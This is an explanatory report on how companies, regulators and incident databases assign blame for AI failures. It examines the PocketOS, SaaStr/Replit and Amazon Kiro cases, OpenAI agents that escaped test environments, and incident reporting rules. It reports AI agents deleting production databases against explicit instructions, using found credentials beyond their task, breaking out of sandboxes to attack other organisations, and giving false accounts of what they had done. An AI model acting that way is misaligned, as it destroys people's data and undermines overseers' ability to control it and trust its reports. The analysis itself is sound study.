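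Like Elish's operators, the AI in the messaging app had limited control, because it could suggest a reply but a person had to send it. But the AI can't lose a job or go to prison, as a human operator can. In a conversation between two people, blaming the AI may do little harm and may even help them stay on good terms. Hohenstein and Jung also found that the suggested replies increased trust between them. At work, blaming the AI could spare the person who chose to send a bad message or the manager who let an AI agent act unsupervised, and neither would have much reason to change what they do.

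## How companies explain AI failures in public

When an AI system fails, the companies involved usually publish their own explanation long before any investigator does, and they have customers and sales to protect. Researchers were studying how companies explain bad results decades before companies used AI agents. In *The justification of organizational performance*, Staw, McKechnie and Puffer (1983) examined letters to shareholders about the past year's results and found that executives tended to credit the company for good results and blame outside conditions for bad ones.

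But companies sometimes accept blame for poor results. Salancik and Meindl studied how chief executives explained results in 18 years of annual reports. Managers of firms with unstable performance claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more often than managers of stable firms did, and they seemed reluctant to blame poor results on events outside their control. Salancik and Meindl argue that these managers had little real control and wanted to appear to have more. Admitting a mistake can therefore serve a company's interests, especially if it can say it has already fixed the problem.

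Researchers can look for self-serving bias in shareholder letters by comparing how a company explains good years and bad ones. They can't do this with a statement about an AI incident alone, because it covers only a failure. But several parties sometimes describe the same incident, and comparing their accounts at least shows what each party left out.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave an account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. After Railway recovered the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database.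 Guardrails fix that*.

Both agree on the basic sequence. The agent was working on something unrelated when it decided to delete a storage volume. It found an API token (a password that lets software give commands to a service) in a file on PocketOS's side and used it to send the command. Railway's system obeyed immediately. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The two accounts differ mainly in what they emphasize:

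| | Crane (PocketOS) | Abdelwahab (Railway) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | PocketOS created the token to manage web domains. Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. | The token had the widest access available. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway didn't make the choice obvious. |
| The agent's action | It guessed that the deletion would affect only a test system, and broke explicit rules against destructive commands. | It misinterpreted its task and used an old route into Railway's system that bypassed newer safeguards. |
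| Missing safeguard | Railway asked for no confirmation and kept backups on the same volume as the data. | Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the old route did not. |
| Cause | "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure" | An agent's misjudgment, combined with an overly powerful token and a route with no way to undo a deletion |

Crane does not list PocketOS among the causes, although the company had left the token where the agent could find it and had no other usable backup from the past three months. The title of Abdelwahab's post refers to "your AI", and much of the post advertises Railway's tools for agents. But Abdelwahab admits two faults in Railway's product, and these admissions are the most credible part of either account because they go against Railway's interest.

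Crane writes that customers cannot limit a Railway token to one kind of operation, one environment or one resource, but Abdelwahab describes tokens that work only for a single project or environment. Such a token might not have prevented the deletion, because a token for managing domains on the live site would still need access to the live environment. Abdelwahab mentions permissions for particular actions only in connection with outside apps.

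Crane was also writing before anyone knew how the incident would end, and he believed the backups had been deleted with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, they only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept copies at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, and that the publication had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Readers could therefore compare the customer's and the host's accounts, but had none from the two companies behind the agent that deleted the volume.

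### The deletion of SaaStr's database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In July 2025, he was building an app by describing what he wanted to an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent could change live data because Replit's apps used the same database for development and for real customers, as Replit acknowledged in a blog post listed by PulseAugur.

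On about the ninth day, the agent ran a command that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce them.

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces posts in which Lemkin wrote that Replit "went rogue". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible", rather than faulting Lemkin for letting an experimental tool near live data. Replit began separating development databases from live ones, and Masad promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their data.

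The Stack was harder on the customer. It called the affair a social media storm and criticized Lemkin's "blithe acceptance" of the agent's statement that it could not restore the data. In its own account, SaaStr raised the possibility of "our fault?" but said only that the team had never imagined the two databases were the same one. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that the deletion would have happened again, but that he would now challenge the agent's claims about it.

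Those claims were unreliable. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. It also said that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin later recovered the data. These errors are a reason to be careful with the PocketOS agent's written "confession", which Crane presents as the agent's admission on the record. When asked why it did something, a language model generates a plausible explanation, which may not describe what caused the action. Crane could check that the safety rules the agent quoted were real, but the confession alone cannot confirm that the agent had "guessed" the deletion would affect only a test system.

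### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a system that customers used. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

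According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same access as the engineers. It also reported that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service, which helps customers track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also called the Financial Times' claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". But Amazon did not deny in the rebuttal that Kiro had deleted the environment, or identify who had configured the access.

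The misconfigured access and Kiro's decision could both have caused the outage. If the outage required both, each has a causal responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Amazon's evidence supports its claim that "misconfigured access controls" caused the outage, but not its claim that the cause was "not AI".

Amazon mainly argues that the AI's involvement was a coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a change made by hand. Gizmodo replies that a person could have made the mistake, but an AI agent did. Neither point settles whether the AI mattered, which depends on how often people and agents make such mistakes when they have the same access. Suppose engineers with overly broad permissions make 10,000 changes by hand and 10,000 similar changes through an agent. If each method causes one outage, Amazon is right that the AI made no difference.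 If the agent causes ten, the same access is ten times as dangerous with an agent, and the AI is an important part of the explanation. Amazon could count these cases, but its statement doesn't give those figures.

The "user" was an Amazon employee, so the company was not shifting blame onto a customer, but its explanation did protect its product, Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon sells subscriptions to Kiro and that its leaders wanted 80 percent of intended users to use it every week. Whether the engineer was a moral crumple zone depends on facts Amazon has not published, such as whether the engineer knew how much access Kiro had.

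Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which The Decoder argues is hard to reconcile with simple user error. The argument has some force, because Amazon decides whether engineers can act without a second check. But Amazon might have added the same rule after a mistake that didn't involve AI, so it doesn't show that Kiro was to blame.

### Who benefits from each explanation

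Blaming the user helps whoever sells the tool, because the product still appears to work and other customers can keep buying it. Whoever gave the AI access benefits from the explanation that it went rogue, since nobody could then have been expected to stop it. This explanation may spare them much of the blame. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking scenarios, participants blamed the human much less when the AI had decided to hack than when the human had ordered it.

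The three cases fit this only partly. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed a user. Lemkin, a customer, blamed the agent. Crane, also a customer, put most of the blame on two suppliers. Replit sold the agent that deleted Lemkin's data, but accepted that its own design had allowed the deletion.

Salancik and Meindl's research suggests a pattern that fits all three companies better, which is to draw attention to a weakness that the company has just fixed or is already fixing. Amazon pointed to access without peer review, Replit to a shared database, and Railway to deletions that nobody could undo. This reassures customers more than admitting that an agent might misjudge its task again. Good engineers also focus on such weaknesses after a failure, because they can change permissions in a day but can't make a language model fully predictable. Public statements alone don't show whether a company chose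 its explanation to reassure people or because it was the most useful one.

Both "user error" and "rogue AI" can distract from how the agent got its access. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that PocketOS's agent broke its instructions but never exceeded the permissions on its token. In Brinsa's example of how several parties can contribute to a failure, a user asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The company has connected the agent to its customer records and email, and the software developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent then emails somebody's private information, the user's request explains very little of the failure. An account that names only the user or only the AI would leave out the company's and the developer's decisions, which made the leak possible.

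### When AI companies' agents left their test environments

In 2026, AI companies also had to explain why their own agents had left test environments and interfered with other organizations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said at a Reuters event in September that in many cases AI companies had announced that their agents "broke loose from our control". He said audit trails later showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). This is a critic's summary of the companies' position, and they may have named other causes too.

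Outside commentators blamed people. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, writes that OpenAI's agents were "improperly sandboxed", meaning nobody had isolated them well enough from outside systems. Bolt attributes the breach to the people responsible for monitoring and stopping the agents. Both explanations are compatible with an agent doing something its developers did not intend, but they focus on the people who should have been ready for it.

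Ferguson's claim that the agents followed instructions also leaves out how closely the instructions matched what the agents did. For example, someone may tell an agent to break into a practice system, and the agent may break into a real one instead. The log would show an instruction to hack, but not an instruction to hack the real system.

### How regulators and courts responded

Ferguson said he would resist "anthropomorphizing" AI agents, or treating them as if they had wills of their own. He compared them to a hammer and argued that the person who wields it should face the consequences. The comparison works when somebody tells an agent to do harm. It works less well for PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database despite the user's rules against destructive commands, because a hammer can't misinterpret instructions. Ferguson could still be right that people should answer for the damage,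 since people chose the agent, gave it access and decided whether it needed approval.

Five days after these remarks, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Brinsa cautions that Ferguson's view is not law. In 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, arguing that a company should not be liable merely for selling something that others could misuse.

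Existing law may not cover every case. In Senate testimony described by Zweifel-Keegan, law professor Paul Ohm said that US hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The main statute applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer, and a developer whose agent unexpectedly attacks someone may not have intended any access. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also finds that existing law may give no clear answer. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from blaming the harm on the AI (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026).

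On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that the court treated the claims as "the defendant's own statements". The ruling was not yet final when Heaton wrote in late June.

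Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves, which is closer to blaming the user than the AI. The court replied that a publisher is responsible for a confident false statement even if a careful reader could disprove it. Two years earlier, Air Canada had blamed the AI, telling a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had invented a discount, was a separate entity responsible for its own mistakes. The tribunal ruled against the airline.

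These decisions settle who is liable, but they don't show whether the company's explanation was biased. A court can hold a company responsible for its AI's output even if the company described the cause of the failure accurately.

### Checking a company's explanation

Amazon had an interest in blaming access controls, but it may have been right about them. Crane also had an interest in blaming Railway, but Railway's deletion route was still unsafe, and Railway confirmed much of his complaint. Checking a company's explanation for bias requires comparing it with logs or an independent finding.

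In the dispute over Kiro, a history of permissions would show who had given the agent its access and when. The engineer's instructions would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion, and approval records would show whether a second person had reviewed the plan. Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC's approach to push companies to keep such records. But the company usually holds them, as Tesla did with its crash data, and can choose which to publish.

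Amazon also wrote an internal postmortem, a report in which engineers analyse what went wrong. The Financial Times puts "outage" in quotation marks when describing this document, which suggests that Amazon's engineers used the word. In public, Amazon called the same event a "brief service interruption" and, according to Engadget, objected to "outage". The difference is small, but comparing the two full documents could show whether the engineers had also named Kiro's decision as a cause.

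## Incident databases and reporting rules

The dispute over Kiro concerned a single failure. To learn what usually goes wrong with AI systems, companies, regulators and researchers collect and count incident reports about many failures. But every report already depends on people's judgments, including who they thought was to blame.

### How a failure becomes a record

The accounting firm's memo with the wrong tax deadline can serve as an example. If the firm keeps a log of AI incidents, the mistake gets into it in five steps:

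1. Somebody notices the failure. The client receives a penalty notice and calls the firm.
2. Somebody decides that it counts as an AI incident and not as an ordinary slip by the reviewer.
3. Somebody decides to file a report.
4. The person who files the report names a cause.
5. A coder, who may never have met anyone involved, puts the report in a category such as "system failure" or "user error".

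An incident log that records only harmful errors gives reviewers no credit for the errors they catch. If a reviewer corrects a wrong date in an AI-written memo, the client files on time and the memo looks like a success for the AI. Suppose the AI makes serious errors in 50 of 1,000 memos, and reviewers catch 45 of them. The log then contains five failures, all in memos that a reviewer signed. A manager who reads it will think that the AI is right 99.5% of the time and that a careless person was involved whenever it failed. But the AI is right only 95% of the time, and reviewers catch 90% of its errors. If the manager ended the reviews, harmful errors would rise from five to 50.

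The self-serving bias may do little to encourage reporting, even though reviewers could claim credit for catching an error. Correcting a date feels like ordinary editing, and employees who hide their use of AI are unlikely to report its errors.

Whom people blame for a failure affects whether they report it as an AI incident. A partner who thinks the reviewer was careless may not count the mistake as an AI incident, and a company that attributes an outage to user error rather than AI, as Amazon did, may leave it out of a log of AI failures. Reviewers have little to lose by reporting a failure they blame on the AI, but they have good reason to keep quiet if they expect to be blamed themselves, unless the firm protects people who report. The company that sold the AI has the opposite incentives, because it has more to lose when the AI is blamed.

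A form with room for only one cause can't correctly record the late filing, which the AI and the reviewer both caused. The coder usually has only the filer's account to work from, so even a careful coder will reproduce its bias. Coders may also blame a person more than a machine when both made mistakes, as Awad and Levine's untrained observers tended to do.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An organization has 100 failures in a year, of which the AI system caused 70 and its operators 30. People label 40% of the system failures as user error and 10% of the operators' errors as system failures. Operators then report 40% of the failures labelled user error and 80% of those labelled system failure.

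| | Really system failures | Really operator errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Labelled user error | 28 | 27 | 55 |
| Labelled system failure | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| Filed as user error | 11.2 | 10.8 | 22 |
| Filed as system failure | 33.6 | 2.4 | 36 |

The organization ends up with 58 reports. The people filing them blame the system in 36, or 62%, which is fairly close to the true figure of 70%. Yet half of the 22 user-error reports actually describe system failures. If managers responded to those 22 reports by retraining the operators, about half of the training would be wasted, and the faults in the system would remain.

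The 62% looks nearly right because two errors partly cancel. Mislabelling lowers the system's share, and operators' reluctance to report user errors raises it. Correcting only one makes the figure less accurate. If operators filed 80% of both system failures and user errors but the labelling stayed the same, the system's share would fall to 45%. The organization would also have 80 reports instead of 58, although nothing had got worse. If people labelled every failure correctly but filed as before, the system's share would rise to 82%.

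An auditor who investigated all 58 reports could find the roughly 14 with the wrong label, but not the 42 failures that nobody reported.

### Who files and who names the cause

Existing records differ in ways that affect each of these steps:

| Record | Who files | Who names the cause | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, using public sources | Journalists, lawyers and others, then the database's annotators | Failures that nobody made public |
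| US crash reports for automated vehicles | Companies that make or operate the vehicles | Nobody has to before a report is due | Less serious crashes |
| US medical device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must, and clinicians and patients may | The filer, sometimes with comments from the manufacturer | Harm that nobody connects with a device |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider, meaning the company that puts the AI system on the market | The provider | Under draft guidance, incidents due to users' wrong or unexpected use |
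| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models, and the public | The filer | Most details, as far as the public is concerned |

### Records built from news reports

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, report that it held more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports. Its editors include any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. This definition doesn't specify who was at fault, so an incident can be included even if an operator made a mistake. It also covers near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

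*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these incident databases contain only what people have reported publicly or volunteered. A near miss is therefore left out unless somebody discloses it. An accountant correcting a date will not make the news the way a car running a red light may.

News coverage probably also affects which companies appear most often. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the deployers with the most incidents in the database are Tesla (39), Facebook (36) and Google (28), while 23 incidents have no known deployer. All three are large companies with many users, and journalists follow them closely, so the ranking is weak evidence of how safe their systems are. In another repository, AIAAIC, 47% of the incidents took place in the US.

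Editors of incident databases have trouble deciding what counts as an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe a backlog of submissions that showed how AI could cause harm but did not meet the test for an incident, and propose a second category, "issues", for them. They also suggest that a category that doesn't presume an incident occurred could encourage companies to disclose a problem first and settle its classification later, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties. Companies could then decide whether to file a report without first arguing about blame.

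The cause of an incident is often impossible to establish from public sources. Paeth and colleagues note that even developers may not know it, because a customer modified the system or nobody kept adequate logs. One of the database's classification schemes therefore marks each technical cause as known or potential. Annotators also record their reasoning and the passage they relied on, so a later reader can check whether they found evidence for a cause or just copied a company's explanation. By 2024, annotators had applied this scheme to 188 incidents.

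A separate scheme for classifying harms covered 214 incidents. Its designers repeatedly revised the definitions to make annotators agree more often, but some disagreement remained, partly because annotators had different personal and cultural experiences. The disagreement is evidence that the classifications are unreliable, but not that annotators favour either people or machines.

AI incidents are hard to count accurately. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examines the monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. According to the paper, the monitor processes news in four-day windows, so it probably lists some incidents several times when newspapers return to a story later.

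How editors group reports can also change who seems to be at fault. McGregor and colleagues call an incident a "variant" if it involves the same AI system as a known incident and has the same causes and similar harms. Grouping variants can reveal that a faulty system caused what look like separate user errors, as grouping could have done in the Horizon scandal. But editors can group incidents by cause only if they have identified the cause correctly, and the common fault may stay hidden if each incident is reported as "user error".

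### Crash reports that don't depend on blame

US rules avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to report certain crashes regardless of fault. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, applies to named manufacturers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a crash must be reported if the system was on during the 30 seconds before impact and the outcome was serious enough, for instance if an airbag deployed or somebody went to hospital.

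The 30 seconds matter because drivers often brake or grab the wheel at the last moment to prevent a crash, which can switch the system off. If the order covered only crashes in which the system was on at impact, crashes in which the driver had just switched it off this way would be treated as ordinary ones.

The companies still supply the information, and they can only report crashes they know about. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data after every crash will probably file more reports than one that waits for customers to complain, even if its cars are no more dangerous. Outsiders also depend on companies to report their data honestly, and the missing crash data in the *Benavides* case shows that they can't take that honesty for granted.

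The current version of the order, which took effect on 16 June 2025 according to NHTSA, is narrower than before. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticizes it for dropping some crashes of Level 2 cars. Companies no longer have to report a crash in which the car needed towing but nobody died or went to hospital, no airbag deployed, and the car did not hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Many of these crashes could have been much worse, so the regulator has lost some of its best evidence about near misses. A fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 would not by itself show that the cars had become safer. In 2026, NHTSA proposed extending and modifying the data collection, and Consumer Reports (2026) submitted comments in May.

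### Reports about medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. A report can describe an incident in which a device may have caused or contributed to a death or injury. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that a report can also describe a malfunction that could do so if it happened again. People can therefore file a report without being sure of the cause, and they can report some near misses.

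*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* notes that each report has one field for a description of the event and another for the manufacturer's comments. If a hospital wrote the description, a researcher could compare the two fields to see whether the manufacturer attributed more of the cause to the user than the hospital did. This may not work if the manufacturer filed the report itself, because both fields could then give the company's view.

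Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, examined 266 of these reports about devices that use machine learning and judged whether each problem lay in the device or in how someone had used it. Device problems made up 93% and use problems 7%, but use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm to a patient. The most common contributor, in 82% of the reports, was a problem with the device's input data, such as a poor image.

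This is very different from accident cases, where operators tend to take the blame. However, people file with MAUDE because they suspect a device, so they may never report many mistakes they consider the user's. The 7% is also only about 19 of the 266 reports. If hospitals report a user's mistake only when it hurts a patient, while manufacturers report device faults whether or not anyone is hurt, use problems will appear more dangerous than they are.

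Lyell and colleagues classified 16% of the reports as involving actual harm and only 4% as near misses in which someone intervened to prevent harm. In the invented accounting firm, reviewers caught nine errors for every one they missed. Hospitals may differ from that firm, but if clinicians regularly caught devices' mistakes and reported them, the reports would probably include more near misses.

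A later study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covers many more devices, 691 in all, and found 489 reported events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These events involved just 36 devices. The other 655 may have been safe, hardly used, or involved in problems that nobody reported, and the count doesn't show which. "Malfunction" describes the type of event, not who was at fault, so the study does not confirm the 93% that Lyell and colleagues found.

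AI errors fit poorly into the category of malfunction. A system that finds 90% of brain bleeds, as its manufacturer promised, is working as intended when it misses one of the other 10%. A radiologist who relied on it and missed the same bleed may see the miss as their own mistake, not a device fault to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* argues that it is unclear how well MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, captures problems that are typical of AI. The FDA had authorized 950 AI/ML devices at the time.

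The codes may hide these problems further. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts reports into 27 broad categories, one of which covers faults in both conventional software and AI systems. A model that misreads a scan could therefore get the same code as a program that crashes, though a crash is obvious to the user and a misreading may look like the user's own error.

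### When the provider decides what caused the harm

The EU's AI Act makes the provider responsible for judging the cause. *Article 73*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the law, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days if someone has died and within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

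In September 2025 the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) advised providers to count an AI's error as a cause of harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even if a person made the final decision. One example is a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI misread a scan. The AI and the doctor can both be causes under this test, as the AI and the reviewer were in the memo case. The guidance also lists misclassifications as examples of incidents, so providers can't dismiss a missed bleed merely because their system usually detects bleeds.

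But the draft excludes incidents that are due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider that labels an incident "user error" may conclude that it has nothing to report. In the worked example, if providers dropped every failure labelled user error, the authorities would receive at most 45 reports, and 28 real system failures would go unreported.

Some exclusion is sensible, because a provider can do little about a user who unpredictably ignores the system's purpose. The draft also keeps "reasonably foreseeable misuse" within the reporting duty. People predictably stop checking a system that usually works, so a provider would have a weak case for calling a doctor's failure to double-check unexpected. But the provider makes this judgment first, and the authorities may never hear of the incident if it decides that it doesn't have to report it. By contrast,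 the EU's separate rules on medical devices, which the draft quotes in a footnote, explicitly count a user's error as an incident when the device's design led to it.

The law protects evidence once a provider has reported an incident. The provider must investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives changes to log files as an example. This helps outsiders check an explanation, but it does little for incidents that are never reported to them.

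### What is in force in the EU

Whether Article 73 already applies is in dispute. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), later postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

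Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also applies these later dates to incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. But Digital Policy Alert reports in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* that the duty began to apply on 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products.

The amendment's wording supports Digital Policy Alert's reading, because it delays only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in another chapter. The law firm White & Case also stresses in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay is limited to Chapter III. But the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a provider can argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, which would leave nothing to report under Article 73. Until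 the Commission or a court settles the question, the duty may formally apply but produce few reports.

Even after the new dates, most high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft, so the exclusion for users' errors may change.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A draft of the accompanying code of practice, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, commits them to describing the chain of events and analysing the root cause. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This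 could make companies more willing to name their own systems as the cause, though a regulator could still use the facts in the report.

Two incidents involving OpenAI show how much discretion companies still have over reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told European regulators about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It argues that the law required a report of that incident but may not require one for similar incidents in future. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report of another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *AI Goes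 Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), written on 30 November about AI breakouts like these, concludes that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

### Confidential reports in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, created a way to report "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced AI models. The state's emergency services office (Cal OES) runs a portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state could compare a report from an employee or customer with the company's own account.

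CalMatters (2025) reports critics' complaints that California's SB 53 keeps too much from the public and targets only companies with annual revenue of $500 million. The complaint about revenue seems too broad for incident reports. The bill's summary in the California Legislature's *SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers* describes an incident channel open to any "frontier developer" and uses the term "large frontier developer" for other duties, such as submitting summaries of risk assessments.

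Confidentiality could make a developer more willing to admit that its own safeguards failed, since customers and competitors won't read the admission. But confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the developer named the right cause.

The public will get only a summary, in annual reports to the California legislature. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. The reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. These exceptions could cover many of the technical details needed to tell a model's failure from an operator's.

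### What researchers have measured and what they infer

Experiments have measured how people assign blame, and studies of the databases have documented some features of the records, such as disagreement between annotators. Other distortions follow from the reporting rules, such as the omission of many less serious crashes.

By contrast, the claim that people who file incident reports mislabel causes in their own favour is an inference from the psychology. So is the claim that they file fewer reports when they expect to be blamed, at least for the records described here. The claim that rescues are missing from the records is also an inference, although the small number of near misses that Lyell and colleagues found is consistent with it. The worked example shows how such distortions could affect a set of records, but it doesn't estimate their size.

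The psychology doesn't predict a single direction of bias in incident records, because users and AI vendors have opposite incentives. Records that depend on manufacturers, such as the EU's, are therefore more likely to understate system failures than records to which users contribute. Researchers could test this with incidents that both a hospital and a manufacturer reported to MAUDE. If manufacturers named user error more often than hospitals did for the same events, then manufacturers would be overreporting user error, hospitals would be underreporting it, or both. An independent investigation of a sample could show which.

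Overlapping reports can also help researchers estimate how many failures nobody reported. Suppose hospitals report 50 incidents, manufacturers report 40, and 20 appear in both sets. Manufacturers reported 20 of the hospitals' 50 incidents, or 40%. If they report 40% of all incidents, the true total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two sets contain 70 different incidents, so about 30 are missing. This calculation assumes that incidents reported by one side are no more likely to be reported by the other. If both sides mainly report dramatic failures, or hospitals alert the manufacturers, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

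Neither comparison would reveal the errors that users corrected without reporting them. The accounting firm could find those by comparing the AI's drafts with the memos the firm sent to clients. Each corrected deadline would be a near miss, even if the reviewer never thought of it as one.

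## Field studies of learning from failure and of ways to correct blame

When an incident report names the wrong cause, most of the harm comes later, when people act on it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that collecting information about AI incidents does not alone produce learning. People also have to work out what went wrong and change it, and someone who blames a failure on outside circumstances may see nothing to change in their own work. Few researchers have tested this idea in real jobs, and the main field study is about heart surgeons, not AI users.

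### What surgeons learned from patients' deaths

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts for ten years from October 1999. Hospitals had recently begun to offer a new kind of bypass operation, in which the surgeon works on a beating heart instead of stopping it. The researchers analysed 6,516 of these operations and counted one as a failure if the patient died in hospital, which happened in about 3% of cases.

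For each operation, they counted the surgeon's earlier successes and failures, and those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They then estimated how each count was related to the odds of death, which are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving:

ln(odds of death) = β₁ × own successes + β₂ × own failures + β₃ × colleagues' successes + β₄ × colleagues' failures + controls

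The controls include the patient's age and illnesses, the date and the hospital. They also include a separate baseline for each surgeon, so the results don't just reflect that weaker surgeons lose more patients.

| One more earlier case | Coefficient | Change in the odds of death |
|---|---|---|
| Own success | −0.0073 | −0.7% |
| Own failure | +0.1709 | +19% |
| Colleague's success | −0.0002 | None (not significant) |
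| Colleague's failure | −0.0354 | −3.5% (p ≈ 0.07) |

For a patient with a 3% risk of dying, one more past failure by the surgeon would be associated with a risk of about 3.5%. KC and colleagues suggest that surgeons learn little from their own failures because they blame them on bad luck or a very sick patient, but that they blame a colleague's failures on something the colleague did and try to avoid doing the same.

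That explanation is a guess, because KC and colleagues did not measure what any surgeon thought had caused a death. They acknowledge that their data can't identify the mechanism. A surgeon might lose confidence after a patient dies. A surgeon whose health is failing might lose several patients in a row, so earlier deaths would predict later ones without causing them. Or hospitals might send a surgeon patients who are sicker than the records show. The researchers found no link between a surgeon's past failures and patients' recorded risk (p = 0.42), but they could not check unrecorded risk.

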